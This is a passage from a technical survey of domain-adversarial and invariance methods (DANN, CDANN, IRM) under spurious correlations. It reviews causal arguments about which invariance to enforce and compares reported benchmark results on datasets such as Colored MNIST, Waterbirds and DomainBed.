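The fourth column of the table assumes a shape feature that is 75% accurate, as in Colored MNIST, and an average domain loss over all examples. At r = 0.85, using colour as the domain label cuts the threshold from 21 to 0.5, because colour then identifies the domain perfectly instead of 55% of the time. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) supports this with a related experiment. A class-conditional penalty on colour itself reached 70.4% accuracy on the reversed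 test domain, against 30.8% for CDANN with the usual domains. Their penalty compared distributions directly instead of using a discriminator, and they chose settings on data that followed the test distribution.

As r approaches 1, CDANN runs short of exceptions, the images with the unusual colour for their class. The discriminator has to compare red and green images of the same class to detect whether a feature depends on colour within that class. At r = 0.99, only 25 of the 2,500 images in each class are exceptions, few enough for a discriminator to memorize, and more than half of all random batches of 64 contain none from either class. Giving each exception 99 times the weight of an ordinary image would not add new examples. Colour also becomes more useful for predicting the label as r increases, so the threshold for λ rises.

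When colour predicts the digit without exception, class-conditional invariance no longer rules colour out. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues trained a network on the digits 5, 6 and 9, giving each digit two colours that no other digit had. A feature that records which digit a colour belongs to is constant within each class, so it satisfies class-conditional invariance. The network still learned shape first and reached up to 95% accuracy on digits with unfamiliar or swapped colours, but in many runs it later began relying on colour. A stronger penalty or a lower learning rate delayed this, so success depended on the training process as well as the objective.

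### The causal choice between the two invariances

Which invariance is better to enforce depends on why the attribute predicts the label. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) start from the idea that a user would want the prediction to stay the same when only the attribute changes. Nobody can observe both versions of a real example, so they derive what this property implies for observed data.

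If the label causes the input, predictions must be independent of the attribute within each class. In film reviews, for example, the reviewer's opinion determines both the star rating and the wording. If comedies get higher ratings, words of praise will be more common in reviews of comedies. Marginal invariance would penalize those words for revealing the genre, although a classifier should use them.

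The answer can reverse when the input causes the label. Suppose readers vote on whether product reviews are helpful, and book reviews are more positive in tone and more likely to get votes. Tone is then spurious. Suppose also that writing quality is a stable feature unrelated to tone. Among reviews with many votes, a negative one is less likely to be about a book, so it probably got its votes because it was well written. Quality and tone are therefore related within that class. With tone as the domain label, CDANN would penalize quality, but DANN would not.

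Kaur and colleagues extend this to several attributes at once and distinguish four cases. The last two columns show whether the stable features satisfy each kind of invariance to the attribute.

| Why the attribute predicts the label | Example | Marginal | Class-conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It does not | Rotation of a digit, if unrelated to its class | Yes | Yes |
| The label causes the attribute | Colour in Colored MNIST | No | Yes |
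| A common cause affects both | Product type affects tone and helpfulness votes | Yes | No |
| Selection into the dataset depends on both | Only films with at least 100 reviews are included | No | Yes |

The entry for selection holds only under an extra assumption, such as that the stable features completely determine the label. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence condition is right in all four cases, so any method that always enforces the same condition must fail on some dataset.

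Experiments on text support matching the penalty to the causal structure of the data. Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, with either a marginal or a class-conditional penalty. In one test, they altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews to carry a spurious signal about the rating. Reversing the signal changed 1.4% of predicted labels under the class-conditional penalty and 2.8% under the best marginal one. In another test, where the product category caused the text, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives. On helpfulness votes, where the text caused the label, the marginal penalty gave the most robust accuracy. These penalties measured the distance between distributions directly, so the results are evidence about which invariance to enforce, not about adversarial training.

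The data may not be enough to choose correctly. One can check whether an attribute is related to the label at all, but Kaur and colleagues show that one generally cannot distinguish the other three cases from data when the stable features also vary between domains. The user then has to specify how the correlation arose, and only comparisons within a domain remain valid. On photographs of toys, where each domain contained different toys and lighting was the spurious attribute, comparing lighting conditions within each class gave 79.7% accuracy, and comparing them within each class and domain gave 85.4%.

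The choice also depends on what the domain label represents. Veitch and colleagues warn that an attribute, such as the tone of a review, is not interchangeable with a source, such as the website the review came from. In Colored MNIST, for example, shape is independent of the original training domains but not of colour.

Even the right independence condition is necessary but not sufficient for a classifier to ignore the attribute. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that satisfying such a condition does not limit how strongly individual predictions depend on the attribute. For example, when the colour changes, a classifier could raise its score for half of the images in a class and lower it for the other half. If the two halves swapped scores, the distribution of scores would be the same for both colours, and no discriminator that received only the scores and the class could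 detect the dependence.

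## Experiments in which the spurious cue is planted

The calculations so far assume ideal extractors and discriminators, and trained networks may behave differently. Planting the cue makes this easy to check because the experimenter knows what each kind of model should score. On the reversed test domain of Colored MNIST, for example, a model that uses only colour should get 10% accuracy, one that uses only shape should get 75%, and one that always predicts the same class should get about 50%.

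### Estimating the two kinds of shift

In 2021, Ye and colleagues sorted seven datasets by whether diversity shift or correlation shift dominates, then compared 16 training methods on them. Their definitions of these shifts refer to features that nobody can list for a real photograph, so they had to estimate both shifts.

1. Train a network to tell training images from test images. It computes eight features from each image and also receives the image's label. The batches balance the classes, which removes label shift.
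2. Estimate how common each combination of feature values is in the training data and in the test data, both overall and within each class.
3. Count combinations that are almost absent from one dataset towards diversity shift, and combinations that occur in both towards correlation shift.

The network in step 1 resembles DomainBed's version of CDANN without the gradient reversal, so its extractor learns to preserve the differences that CDANN is trained to remove. The procedure needs labelled test data, so it can sort benchmarks but can't help someone with a new, unlabelled domain.

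Ye and colleagues checked the procedure on versions of Colored MNIST with one training domain, where the colour code flips with probability 0.1. They used flip probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 at test, for which the formula gives correlation shifts of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The estimates were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0, so they follow the exact values, but the nonzero ones are 10 to 20% too low. Two standard distances between input distributions hardly changed over the same range, because red and green stay equally common.

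Four of the seven datasets had no measurable correlation shift. Their estimated diversity shifts were 0.81 for PACS, 0.17 for OfficeHome, 0.92 for the camera-trap images of Terra Incognita, and 1.07 for Camelyon17, which contains microscope images of tissue from five hospitals. The Camelyon17 estimate is very rough, with an error of 0.80 and a value above the theoretical maximum of 1. The other three datasets had mostly correlation shift, estimated at 0.55 for Colored MNIST, 0.29 for CelebA and 0.24 for NICO.

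The cues in CelebA and NICO occur naturally, but Ye and colleagues set their strength by choosing the images. In CelebA, the task is to predict whether the celebrity in a photograph is blond. In the two training domains, 96% and 92% of the images show either a blond woman or a man who isn't blond. At test, the four combinations of gender and hair color are equally common, so a model that uses only gender would score 50%. NICO contains photographs of animals and vehicles. In training, at least 95% of the animals are in forests or on grass, and at least 95% of the vehicles are on snow or beaches. At test, 90% of the images in each class have the other class's settings, so a model that uses only the setting would score 10%.

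### Sixteen methods on seven datasets

The 16 methods include ERM and DANN but not CDANN. For every method and dataset, Ye and colleagues tried 20 random settings, kept the best model, and repeated the search three times. They trained a small network on Colored MNIST and ResNet-18 on the other datasets.

The tables below show eight of the methods. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) penalizes a direct measure of the distance between the domains' features. CORAL penalizes differences in the features' covariances. Both aim for much the same invariance as DANN but don't use a discriminator. VREx penalizes differences in loss between domains, GroupDRO gives more weight to the domain with the highest loss, and RSC hides the features that most influence a prediction during training. A method gains a point for each dataset where it beats ERM by more than ERM's margin of error, and loses a point for each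 dataset where it trails ERM by more than that margin.

| Diversity shift | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSC | 82.8% | 62.9% | 43.6% | 94.9% | +2 |
| MMD | 81.7% | 63.8% | 38.3% | 94.9% | +2 |
| ERM | 81.5% | 63.3% | 42.6% | 94.7% | 0 |
| CORAL | 81.6% | 63.8% | 38.3% | 94.2% | 0 |
| IRM | 81.1% | 63.0% | 42.0% | 95.0% | −1 |
| VREx | 81.8% | 63.5% | 40.7% | 94.1% | −1 |
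| GroupDRO | 80.4% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 95.2% | −1 |
| DANN | 81.1% | 62.9% | 39.5% | 94.9% | −2 |

| Correlation shift | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VREx | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% | +1 |
| GroupDRO | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% | +1 |
| ERM | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% | 0 |
| IRM | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% | 0 |
| MMD | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% | −1 |
| RSC | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% | −1 |
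| CORAL | 30.0% | 86.3% | 70.8% | −1 |
| DANN | 24.5% | 86.0% | 69.4% | −3 |

No method had a positive score on both kinds of shift. The other eight methods scored between −4 and +1 on diversity shift and between −2 and 0 on correlation shift, which leaves DANN last on correlation shift. Its average accuracy over the three datasets is also the lowest, at 60.0%. (The paper prints 59.7% for DANN and 56.6% for another method, MLDG, but MLDG's own accuracies average 61.6%.)

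The scores make some small differences look important. ERM's margin of error on PACS rounds to zero, so DANN's score drops by one there for trailing ERM by 0.4 points. Under diversity shift, DANN trails by a sizeable amount only on Terra Incognita, where the gap is 3.1 points. Under correlation shift, it trails by 1.2 points on CelebA and 2.7 on NICO, but both methods have margins of error of about 1.6 points on NICO. Only the gap on Colored MNIST is clearly larger than the noise.

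DANN's 24.5% on Colored MNIST is far below 50%, so the selected models still relied mainly on colour. Conditions were favourable to DANN, since Ye and colleagues used test-domain selection for this dataset and searched values of λ up to 100. If any DANN run had ended with features that carried no information, it would have scored about 50% and been selected. None did, which fits the calculation that colour satisfies DANN's constraint at every λ. The calculation doesn't explain why DANN scored below ERM, since it gives 10% for both. Scores above 10% come from runs that differ from the ideal solution, and the search may have found better ones for ERM.

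MMD's 50.7% is well above ERM's score, but almost exactly what a model would get by always guessing the same label. Its margin of error was only 0.1 points, compared with about 2 for IRM and VREx. Since three separate searches gave results so close to each other and to 50%, they probably selected models with collapsed features rather than models that had replaced colour with shape. Ye and colleagues do not say this; it is my inference, and inspecting the predictions would settle it. IRM and VREx scored above 50%, which a model cannot do here by guessing or by following the training relation between colour and label.

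IRM's success did not carry over to the photographs. It was 1.8 points behind ERM on CelebA and 1.2 ahead on NICO, within the margin of error. On both datasets, ERM scored far above a model that uses only the spurious cue, so it was already relying largely on other features, and the other methods had less to correct.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST with unlabelled target images

DANN was designed for settings with unlabelled images from the test domain, so having such images should help it. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, using three datasets with known spurious cues. They divided each dataset into four groups, one for each combination of label and attribute. The three largest groups were the labelled source and the smallest was the target, which had 56 unlabelled images for Waterbirds,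 1,387 for CelebA and 2,998 for Colored MNIST.

This split is very difficult for methods that match distributions. In Waterbirds, the source contains no waterbirds on land, so it has no examples from which a network could learn not to rely on a land background. The target contains only waterbirds on land, and therefore only one class. If 25% of source images showed waterbirds, a classifier with perfectly matched features and no source error would also label 25% of target images as waterbirds, so its target accuracy would be only 25%.

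DANN even penalizes the stable feature, bird type, more than the spurious one, background. Waterbirds are rare in the source, where most images show landbirds on land, but every target image shows a waterbird. Land backgrounds are common in both domains, so bird type predicts the domain better than background does.

Kim and colleagues used ResNet-50 and tuned every method on ten labelled target images per class. Among the baselines, MK-MMD matches feature distributions directly, MCD adjusts the features until two classifiers agree on the target, and ATDOC trains on predicted target labels. GroupDRO gives more weight to the source group with the highest loss, so it needs group labels.

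| Accuracy on the target group | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| DANN | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| CDAN | 46.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% |
| MK-MMD | 45.1% | 27.7% | 2.8% |
| CORAL | 50.9% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| MCD | 59.0% | 30.7% | 1.9% |
| ATDOC | 47.3% | 31.8% | 3.1% |
| GroupDRO | 61.4% | 63.0% | 3.4% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
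| The same, tuned without target labels | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |
| GroupDRO, trained with target labels | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

Four other baselines scored 37 to 57% on Waterbirds, 24 to 55% on CelebA and 1 to 4% on Colored MNIST. DANN was the worst method on Waterbirds and CelebA, and tied with ERM for last on Colored MNIST. CDAN, which adds predicted classes to the discriminator's input, beat DANN on Waterbirds but trailed ERM on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

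Scarce target data cannot be the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues also ran DANN on transfers between ordinary digit datasets, where the target contains every class and no planted cue.

| Accuracy on the target digits | SVHN → MNIST | MNIST → USPS | USPS → MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 59.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| DANN, 100 target images per class | 66.0% | 82.0% | 74.8% |
| DANN, 10 target images per class | 61.2% | 74.3% | 51.1% |

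DANN beat ERM in five of the six cases, including two with only 100 target images in total. On CelebA it lost to ERM by 12 points, even though it had 1,387 target images. Having too few images may still have hurt DANN on Waterbirds, where a discriminator could easily memorize 56 images.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the spurious cue from the effect of label shift, because the target differs from the source in both. A target with all four groups in equal numbers would have tested the cue more cleanly. Tuning may also have contributed to DANN's poor results. DANN is almost the same as ERM when λ is near zero, so a search that included such values and used labelled target images should have avoided a 12-point drop.

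Kim and colleagues' method, which does not match distributions, fits ten classifiers to random samples of the source and labels the target images with a mixture of their predictions. It then trains a final classifier to do well under the least favourable mixture, while also shifting the target features by a limited amount in the most harmful direction. Its large gains should be treated with some caution, because the target contains only one class, and a classifier that always predicted that class would score 100%. The comparison gives accuracy on the target group alone, so a method could have gained partly by predicting that class more often everywhere. Even so, no method came near a usable score on Colored MNIST without target labels.

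### Known cues in regression

A spurious attribute can also distort predictions of a number, such as a temperature. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied four such tasks in *Shortcut to Nowhere*. The attributes are natural rather than planted, but they are known and labelled.

- **UTKFace:** predict a person's age from a photograph, with ethnicity as the attribute.
- **SkyFinder:** predict the temperature from an outdoor webcam image, with the camera as the attribute.
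- **PovertyMap:** predict a poverty index from a satellite image, with the country as the attribute.
- **CodeNet:** predict how many milliseconds a program runs, with the programming language as the attribute.

Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the three image tasks and the decoder of a pretrained language model on CodeNet. The baselines include several ways of giving rare examples more weight. Inverse reweighting divides each example's weight by how common its kind is, square-root reweighting does this less strongly, and LDS first smooths the counts over nearby target values. Another baseline, RnC, trains the features to reflect the order of the target values. Xu and colleagues' own methods, L-MDS and F-MDS, also smooth the counts across similar attributes, such as cameras with similar temperatures. L-MDS measures similarity by the target values and F-MDS by the learned features. The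 table shows mean absolute error, so lower is better.

| Method | UTKFace | SkyFinder | PovertyMap | CodeNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 7.39 | 3.68 | 0.504 | 268.7 |
| DANN | 7.97 | 4.04 | 0.689 | 276.0 |
| Inverse reweighting | 8.42 | 4.25 | 0.522 | 253.7 |
| Square-root reweighting | 7.31 | 3.53 | 0.512 | 248.2 |
| LDS | 7.23 | 3.85 | 0.501 | 263.1 |
| GroupDRO | 7.43 | 3.62 | 0.492 | not tested |
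| RnC | 7.38 | 3.49 | 0.494 | not tested |
| L-MDS | 7.30 | 3.54 | 0.486 | 243.4 |
| F-MDS | 7.22 | 3.56 | 0.488 | 250.5 |

DANN had a higher error than ERM on all four tasks, by 3% on CodeNet, 8% on UTKFace, 10% on SkyFinder and 37% on PovertyMap. But inverse reweighting, which is also simpler than DANN, had a higher error than DANN on UTKFace and SkyFinder.

Removing a shortcut could still justify a higher overall error. If DANN removes the shortcut, it should do worse than ERM on combinations of attribute and target value that are common in training, where the shortcut works, and better on rare or missing combinations, where it fails. We can check this with Xu and colleagues' breakdown, in which each cell gives ERM's error followed by DANN's.

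| Training examples of the combination | UTKFace | SkyFinder | PovertyMap | CodeNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 100 | 4.34 → 4.63 | 2.27 → 2.57 | 0.256 → 0.796 | 165.4 → 148.3 |
| 20 to 100 | 6.24 → 6.65 | 2.94 → 3.32 | 0.335 → 0.574 | 268.8 → 292.9 |
| Fewer than 20 | 7.19 → 7.88 | 4.49 → 4.83 | 0.494 → 0.598 | 529.8 → 551.4 |
| None | 9.83 → 10.67 | 5.22 → 5.56 | 0.744 → 1.003 | not reported |

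DANN did worse on the rare and missing combinations in every task. On CodeNet it improved only the most common combinations, the opposite of what removing a shortcut would do. On PovertyMap its error on the common combinations more than tripled, which suggests it damaged the features in general.

If the discriminator was trained to predict the attribute, a likely reason is that matching the features forces errors. Suppose one camera's training images average 0 degrees, another's average 20 degrees, and both supply equally many images. Perfectly matched features give both cameras the same average prediction, so the mean absolute error across all the images is at least 10 degrees. Training has to compromise between accuracy and invariance, and the resulting features can be worse even on a test set where temperature no longer depends on the camera.

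Xu and colleagues built one dataset with a planted cue but report only ERM on it. The task is to predict the rotation of a handwritten 2, and each of four background colours appears mostly with its own 45-degree range of angles. ERM's average error was 7.5 degrees for combinations of colour and angle with more than 100 training examples and 13.5 degrees for those with none. In a related experiment, the error grew smoothly as the angle moved away from a colour's usual range, whereas classification errors under the same pattern of colours were close to all-or-nothing. Regression can therefore reveal partial reliance on a cue that a count of wrong labels might miss.

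### Varying the strength of the cue

The previous studies fix how strongly the cue predicts the label. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) varied that strength in text classification tasks and compared ERM with IRM in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They froze DistilBERT, a small language model, and trained only a linear classifier on its features. The three tasks were to predict whether an Amazon book review is helpful, what topic a news article covers, and what genre a film is, given its plot.

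They created the spurious correlation in three ways. In the first, the label determined which extra token they inserted before common words such as "the" and "of". The token agreed with the label in 70% of texts in one training domain, 90% in the other, and in none of the test texts. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted cue. In the third, they selected texts so that an existing property agreed with the label. Each table cell gives ERM's test accuracy followed by IRM's.

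| Source of the correlation | Amazon reviews | News topics | Film genres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The label determines the cue | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| A common cause affects both | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection of texts | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM won in all nine cases, but it lost 2 to 12 points of accuracy on data like the training data, where the cue still works. Grunenwald and colleagues then varied the gap between the two training domains while keeping the average strength of the cue constant. With no gap, the training data contain no evidence that the cue is unstable, and IRM gives the same result as ERM. A small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the cue, and accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened.

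The same gap determines how much CDANN's discriminators can detect. With agreement of 70% and 90% and two equally common classes, a class-conditional discriminator could identify the domain from the token alone 60% of the time. The token would give DANN's discriminator no information, like colour in Colored MNIST. The experiment would therefore be a good test of CDANN, but neither Grunenwald and colleagues nor the three studies above included that method. Kaur and colleagues did include CDANN in their experiments, and it performed poorly. DomainBed also reports results for CDANN on Colored MNIST.

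### From planted cues to natural ones

Planted cues can show that a method fails even when the spurious feature is simple, strong and known. Success on them is weaker evidence about natural data, as IRM's results on CelebA and NICO suggest. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that inserted tokens don't capture gradual differences in style or word choice. In the experiments where the label determined the cue, they also flipped 20% of the labels so that the real content of the text wouldn't dominate. Colored MNIST also flips labels for this purpose. Flipping makes the planted cue more useful to a model than the stable features, and natural cues may not have this advantage.

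How much a network relies on a cue also depends on how hard the rest of the task is. Grunenwald and colleagues tested this by training models to tell two professions apart from biographies, with gender as the spurious attribute. Gender and profession are naturally associated, but they strengthened the association to 99% and 80% in the two training domains and reversed it at test. For the five most similar pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, ERM averaged 28.3% and IRM 72.3%. For the five least similar pairs, such as rapper and nurse, where the text offered other clear differences between the professions, ERM averaged 58.4% and IRM 85.3%.

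The experimenters built these training domains to differ in the strength of the cue, but naturally occurring domains may not differ in this way. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on predicting whether one sentence follows from another. In that work, IRM helped little when the domains were genres of text, and helped more when researchers built domains that differed in how common a known bias was.

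Natural cues can also be hard to separate from useful information. In a final experiment, the name added to film reviews was Morgan Freeman, mostly in positive reviews, or Adam Sandler, mostly in negative ones. A misleading name lowered ERM's accuracy by 18.6 points. A strong IRM penalty reduced that drop to 4.9 points, although this is an average in which opposite effects in the two classes partly cancelled. But the penalty also lowered accuracy on the original reviews, without added names, from 75.9% to 71.6%. The language model had learned associations with these names before the experiment, and suppressing them apparently removed some information about sentiment.

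## Benchmarks and field data

Outside experiments with a planted cue, usually nobody knows which features are spurious. But a user can measure whether DANN or CDANN raises accuracy on a domain that was missing from training. By 2020, many papers had reported gains from such methods, but they used different networks, datasets and selection rules, and some did not explain how they had chosen their settings.

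### Nine methods under equal conditions

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote DomainBed to remove these differences by putting every method through the same procedure. The first version of their paper, from July 2020, compares ERM, DANN, CDANN, MMD, CORAL, IRM, GroupDRO, Mixup and MLDG. Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, and MLDG simulates the move to a new domain during training.

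1. Hide one domain of a dataset, and set aside 20% of every domain for choosing settings.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings and train a network with each.
3. Pick a network by each of the three selection rules (held-out training data, leaving one domain out, and test-domain selection), and measure its accuracy on the hidden domain.
4. Do this for every domain, then repeat the entire study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits.

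Repeating the search matters because a method can come out ahead in a single comparison through a lucky search. The study required training 45,900 networks. Of these, 16,740 were trained with one of the 31 domains hidden, and the rest were trained with a second domain also missing, as the leave-one-domain-out rule requires.

For the five datasets of natural images and drawings, every method started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Training also used random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey. For the two MNIST datasets, every method trained a small network from scratch without these image changes. The table shows accuracy on the hidden domains when settings were chosen using held-out training data.

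| Dataset | Domains | Classes | ERM | DANN | CDANN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored MNIST | 3 strengths of the colour cue | 2 | 52.0% | 51.5% | 51.9% |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles | 10 | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| VLCS | 4 photo collections | 5 | 77.4% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| PACS | 4 styles | 7 | 85.7% | 84.6% | 82.8% |
| OfficeHome | 4 styles | 65 | 67.5% | 65.4% | 65.6% |
| Terra Incognita | 4 camera locations | 10 | 47.2% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
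| DomainNet | 6 styles | 345 | 41.2% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| Average | | | 67.0% | 66.4% | 66.1% |

CORAL had the highest average, at 67.2%. Under each of the three rules, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point.

DANN and CDANN trail ERM by more on some datasets than they do on average. On DomainNet, which has by far the most images and classes, they trail by 2.8 and 2.3 points, with standard errors of 0.2 points or less. On OfficeHome, they trail by about two points, with standard errors of about half a point. The gaps on PACS are less certain because DANN and CDANN varied more between repetitions there. CORAL is also designed to make features similar across domains, but it beat ERM on both OfficeHome (68.6%) and DomainNet (41.8%). DANN and CDANN may therefore trail because of the adversarial training, or because they aim to match entire distributions while CORAL matches only means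 and covariances.

ERM also beat the best result that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could find in the literature on each of the four datasets they checked, by 0.8 points on Rotated MNIST, 1.2 on PACS, 1.5 on VLCS and 2.0 on OfficeHome. They suspect that the larger network, the altered training images, careful tuning and, for Rotated MNIST, more training data were responsible. CDANN benefited from these changes too. Its average on PACS rose by about 14 points, from 68.9% in Li and colleagues' original experiments to 82.8% in DomainBed, whereas CDANN and ERM differ by less than four points in either study. A gain over a weak baseline is therefore poor evidence for a method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not think their result refutes the earlier papers, however, because a competing method might still improve on ERM when both use the better techniques.

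### The exceptions: VLCS and Terra Incognita

DANN and CDANN both beat ERM on VLCS and Terra Incognita when settings were chosen using held-out training data. Only one of these advantages remained under the other selection rules.

| Dataset and selection rule | ERM | DANN | CDANN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLCS, held-out training data | 77.4% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| VLCS, leaving one domain out | 76.8% | 77.7% | 74.0% |
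| VLCS, test-domain selection | 77.8% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Terra Incognita, held-out training data | 47.2% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| Terra Incognita, leaving one domain out | 46.2% | 45.7% | 40.6% |
| Terra Incognita, test-domain selection | 52.7% | 51.6% | 51.0% |

On VLCS, DANN beats ERM under all three rules. Under the rule that uses held-out training data, it does so on each of the four photo collections, by 0.9 to 1.9 points. CDANN beats ERM under two rules but trails it by 2.8 points under the third. On Terra Incognita, both methods have a small advantage over ERM under the first rule, though this is probably noise, at least for CDANN. Both trail ERM under the other two rules.

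The theory of label shift would not have predicted success on VLCS. According to counts in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (Chen and Seghouane, 2026), people are the main subject of 61% of the images in VLCS's Caltech101 collection but only 39% of those in its SUN09 collection. If DANN matched the features of these two collections perfectly, its error rates on them would add up to at least 22 percentage points. The networks that won on VLCS therefore probably matched the collections only loosely. If so, the discriminator may have helped as a general regularizer, as Ganin and colleagues suspected in their own experiments.

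### Colored MNIST, domain by domain

DomainBed's results on Colored MNIST differ considerably between test domains, even though every method averages about 52%, which looks like guessing. Each domain is identified here by how often colour agrees with the label.

| Selection rule | Test domain | ERM | DANN | CDANN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out training data | 90% agreement | 72.7% | 72.0% | 72.2% |
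| | 80% agreement | 73.2% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| | 10% agreement | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Leaving one domain out | 90% agreement | 46.0% | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| | 80% agreement | 46.6% | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| | 10% agreement | 10.0% | 10.2% | 11.8% |
| Test-domain selection | 90% agreement | 72.3% | 72.6% | 72.4% |
| | 80% agreement | 73.1% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| | 10% agreement | 30.0% | 29.3% | 40.5% |

(For the leave-one-domain-out rule, the paper's summary gives averages of 29.0% for DANN and 31.1% for CDANN, but these rows average 33.4% and 37.2%.)

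Only the domain with 10% agreement tests whether a method removes the spurious feature. When either of the other two is held out, the training data includes the reversed domain, and colour agrees with the label in 45% or 50% of the pooled images. Colour is then almost useless for prediction, so ERM learns shape on its own, and all three methods come close to the 75% accuracy that shape allows.

The leave-one-domain-out rule does badly even in these easy cases. If the hidden domain has 90% agreement, the training domains have 80% and 10%, and each network is trained on one of these and tested on the other. A colour-based network trained on the 80% domain scores 10% on the other, while one trained on the 10% domain learns to read colour in reverse and scores 20%. A network that has learned nothing scores about 50% in both tests. The rule therefore selects settings that prevent learning, and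 the network retrained with them also scores about 50%.

On the reversed domain, DANN never did noticeably better than ERM, in line with the worked calculation. CDANN did better, at 40.5% against ERM's 30.0%, but only when settings were chosen using the test domain. Its margin of error was 3.8 points, so the improvement is probably real. CDANN's score was still below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the selected networks were relying heavily on colour.

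The training itself is a more likely cause of CDANN's shortfall than a search with too few large values of λ, because the difference in colour within a single batch is so faint. About one random draw of λ in six exceeds the calculated threshold of 21, so about 98% of searches with 20 draws should include at least one value that large.

### Reruns from 2026

Chen and Seghouane reran ERM and CDANN on four of the datasets, using ResNet-50 and three random seeds. They used a common set of training settings instead of searching for the best ones. The DomainBed rows are from the July 2020 paper and use settings chosen on held-out training data.

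| | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM, DomainBed | 85.7% | 77.4% | 67.5% | 47.2% | 69.5% |
| CDANN, DomainBed | 82.8% | 78.2% | 65.6% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| ERM, rerun | 84.1% | 74.5% | 67.1% | 49.0% | 68.7% |
| CDANN, rerun | 83.6% | 76.2% | 66.7% | 48.9% | 68.9% |

In the rerun, CDANN is within half a point of ERM on three datasets and 1.7 points ahead on VLCS. Most of that lead comes from one of the four photo collections. But CDANN also beat ERM on VLCS in Li and colleagues' experiments and in DomainBed under two of the three rules, so the advantage, though small, seems to be a real property of the dataset. On the other datasets where it had trailed ERM in DomainBed, the gaps almost disappeared in the rerun, which suggests that they depended on the settings.

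Chen and Seghouane also reprint DomainBed's figures for other methods, marking them as copied. These differ from the July 2020 figures, probably because they come from a later version of the benchmark. On the same four datasets, ERM averages 68.9% instead of 69.5%, and CORAL averages 70.3% instead of 69.7%, so CORAL's lead is 1.4 points instead of 0.2. When Chen and Seghouane ran CORAL themselves, it trailed ERM by 1.8 points, mainly because it scored only 41.6% on Terra Incognita. Differences of one or two points between methods don't persist when the training code changes, so neither DomainBed's ranking nor any later one deserves much weight when methods score that close together.

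*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap, with DANN at 52.2% and ERM at 59.8% over four datasets.

| | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM, DomainBed | 85.7% | 67.5% | 47.2% | 41.2% | 60.4% |
| DANN, DomainBed | 84.6% | 65.4% | 48.4% | 38.4% | 59.2% |
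| ERM, Nguyen and colleagues | 83.8% | 66.6% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 59.8% |
| DANN, Nguyen and colleagues | 79.4% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 31.6% | 52.2% |

I would not read this as evidence that DANN is eight points worse than ERM. Nguyen and colleagues describe their baselines as "reported or reproduced" without saying which are which. Their ERM results at all four Terra Incognita camera locations match DomainBed's July 2020 results to the last decimal, including the margins of error, so they almost certainly copied those numbers. The DANN result must come from somewhere else, since DomainBed's is ten points higher. Other methods also score lower in their table than in DomainBed. MMD, for example, scores 20.5% on DomainNet in their table and 39.4% in DomainBed. If the ERM and DANN rows come from different sets of experiments, the difference between them also reflects how those experiments were run.

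Nguyen and colleagues ran better-controlled comparisons. Their network contains six small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each contributes to a prediction. The training penalizes differences between domains within each class, as CDANN does, but measures those differences directly instead of using a discriminator. Without this penalty, the network scored 89.1% on PACS. Applying the penalty to every pair of domains lowered accuracy to 87.1%. Applying it only to pairs that the router assigned to the same expert raised accuracy to 90.9%, but this gain depended on additional penalties on the router. Without those, the selective version scored 89.0%, no better than the network with no domain penalty.

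They also varied the weight of the selective penalty on one split of PACS.

| Weight of the penalty | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
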